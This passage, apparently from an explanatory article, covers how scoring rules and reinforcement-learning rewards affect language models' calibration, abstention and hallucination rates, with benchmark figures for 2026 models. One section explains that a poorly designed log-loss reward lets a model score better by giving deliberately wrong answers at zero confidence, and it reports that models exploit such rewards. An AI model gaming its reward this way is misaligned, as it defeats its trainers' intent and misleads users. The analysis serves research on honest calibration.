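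The paper mainly concerns what developers have reason to adopt. The safeguard looks harmful when judged by ordinary accuracy, which falls from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. When the grading rule is stated, the safeguard helps at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining would make no sense at zero, so the researchers replaced the safeguard there with one that picks the better of the two answers, which makes that result less impressive. The experiment measures the incentive to adopt a safeguard but doesn't test whether developers would respond to it.

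Part of the proposal is in use. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, scores models the same way. In a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis also gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

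### What reward training does to calibration

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D agreed well with how often each was right. After reinforcement learning, the agreement was visibly worse. The comparison is useful because it uses two versions of the same model, but it covers only that model and only questions answered with a single letter.

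The overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in post-trained models fits this pattern. The confidence that models stated was also poorly calibrated. In mid-2025, most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, and none answered 30% of the questions correctly. The negative scores on SimpleQA show that the leading models of early 2026 were still overconfident. These models were finished products whose developers had used several kinds of post-training, so the scores can't show how much of the overconfidence came from rewards.

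Reinforcement learning doesn't have to do this. It depends on the reward. Suppose the model samples answer $i$ and receives 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the probability $q_i$ it gave that answer. The average push is then

$$\sum_i (d_i - q_i)\,\nabla q_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_i (q_i - d_i)^2$$

The sum on the right is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true chances, so training moves the probabilities toward the true chances, as it does under the Brier score. At 0.7 and 0.3, the average reward is zero for both answers, so on average training leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.9 and 0.1, the average reward is −0.2 for the likelier answer and +0.2 for the other, which moves the model back toward 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the reward for a right answer by $q_i$, instead of subtracting $q_i$, would cancel the extra factor in the earlier formula and reproduce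 log loss exactly.

*SanSi* compares the subtracted version with ordinary supervised training, using three runs of each. It measures expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Run | Accuracy, reward | Accuracy, supervised | Calibration error, reward | Calibration error, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
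| 1 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.093 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 72.6% | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 71.7% | 72.0% | 0.064 | 0.079 |

Calibration was slightly better in all three runs, at almost the same accuracy. This shows that learning from sampled answers needn't harm calibration. But *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the right option is known in advance, scoring the probabilities directly has the same optimum and avoids the noise of sampling.

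### Rewards for stated confidence

A chatbot's answer can take so many wordings that its probability is hard to compute. Damani and colleagues got around this in 2025 with a method called RLCR, in which the model writes a confidence $q$ next to its answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the average reward is then $p^2$. This still favours the likelier answer. In the 70/30 case, the first answer with a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49, and the second with 0.3 earns 0.09. The model should therefore maximise when it chooses the answer and match when it states the confidence. The information that sampling used to carry moves into a number the user can read.

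Log loss on the stated confidence would also give the best expected score for honest confidence in any given answer, but combining it with a point for being right creates a bad incentive. A model can always avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The table compares this strategy with giving the best available answer and an honest confidence.

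| Response | Point for being right only | With Brier penalty | With log loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 70% chance | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Best answer, 30% chance | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| A date for an unlearned birthday | 0.003 | 0.00001 | −0.016 |
| Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the log loss penalty, the deliberate error earns more expected reward than the best answer whenever that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving the penalty a smaller weight lowers this threshold, but never to zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly chosen rewards on practical datasets, which Damani and colleagues' experiments had not clearly shown.

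The Brier version has a close connection to the threshold proposal, which *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works out. Suppose the threshold $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever $q$ is above it. With 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error, the average score is

$$\int_0^q c\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = qc + \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

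Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives $2qc - q^2$, which is the RLCR reward. Training on stated confidence is therefore equivalent to training on every threshold at once. The paper adopted this approach because sampling the thresholds one by one was unstable. Any distribution of thresholds without gaps also gives a strictly proper scoring rule.

A different spread of $t$ gives a score related to log loss. If we average the version with deductions of $t/(1-t)$ evenly over $t$, a right answer scores $q$ and a wrong one scores $q + \ln(1-q)$, so the penalty for a wrong answer again grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. An honest attempt, with $q = p$, now averages $p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is never negative, so a deliberate error no longer scores better. The simpler combination failed because of how it added the logarithm to the point for being right, not because it used a logarithm.

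The successors to RLCR mostly address practical problems in learning. Under RLCR's reward, when the stated confidence is 0, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests that this overlap may make training sensitive to the data, and proposes a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

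A harder problem is that the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to write, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stresses. Training compares several sampled replies to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every reply states 95%, there is no evidence that 70% would have earned a higher reward, so training cannot find a calibrated policy even though one would still be best under the reward.

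A model can fabricate answers even when its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Under RLCR's reward, the best reply about the unlearned birthday is still a date, now with a stated confidence of 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". Nobody would want to read such answers, so a chatbot would be more useful if it withheld them. To do that, it needs a probability and a threshold below which it doesn't answer.

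### Error rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience asks difficult questions about business, law, health, science and other fields. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67. The table breaks down the results of three models that led on accuracy when tested. The spring and September figures come from the earlier set of questions. All figures except the share of right answers are calculated from rounded scores.

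| Model | Tested in 2026 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Errors fell by two thirds in under a year, even though the newer questions are harder for most models because the company removed those that had become too easy. But the share of questions left without a definite answer barely changed. Most of the improvement seems to come from more correct answers, and when Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

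Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate in December, at 4%. If such a model got half the questions right, it would give wrong answers to only 2% of all the questions. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong.

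Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it changed the hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Because Astra's reported rate halved without any change to the model, it isn't comparable with a rate from another test.

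These rates don't show whether a wrong answer was a guess, a copied mistake or a failure to retrieve a stored fact. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train the same base model under different scoring rules, as Kang and colleagues did on a small scale.

Missing facts alone don't determine how often a chatbot fabricates, since models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they abstain. The abstention rate can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank Mythos 5.1 higher.
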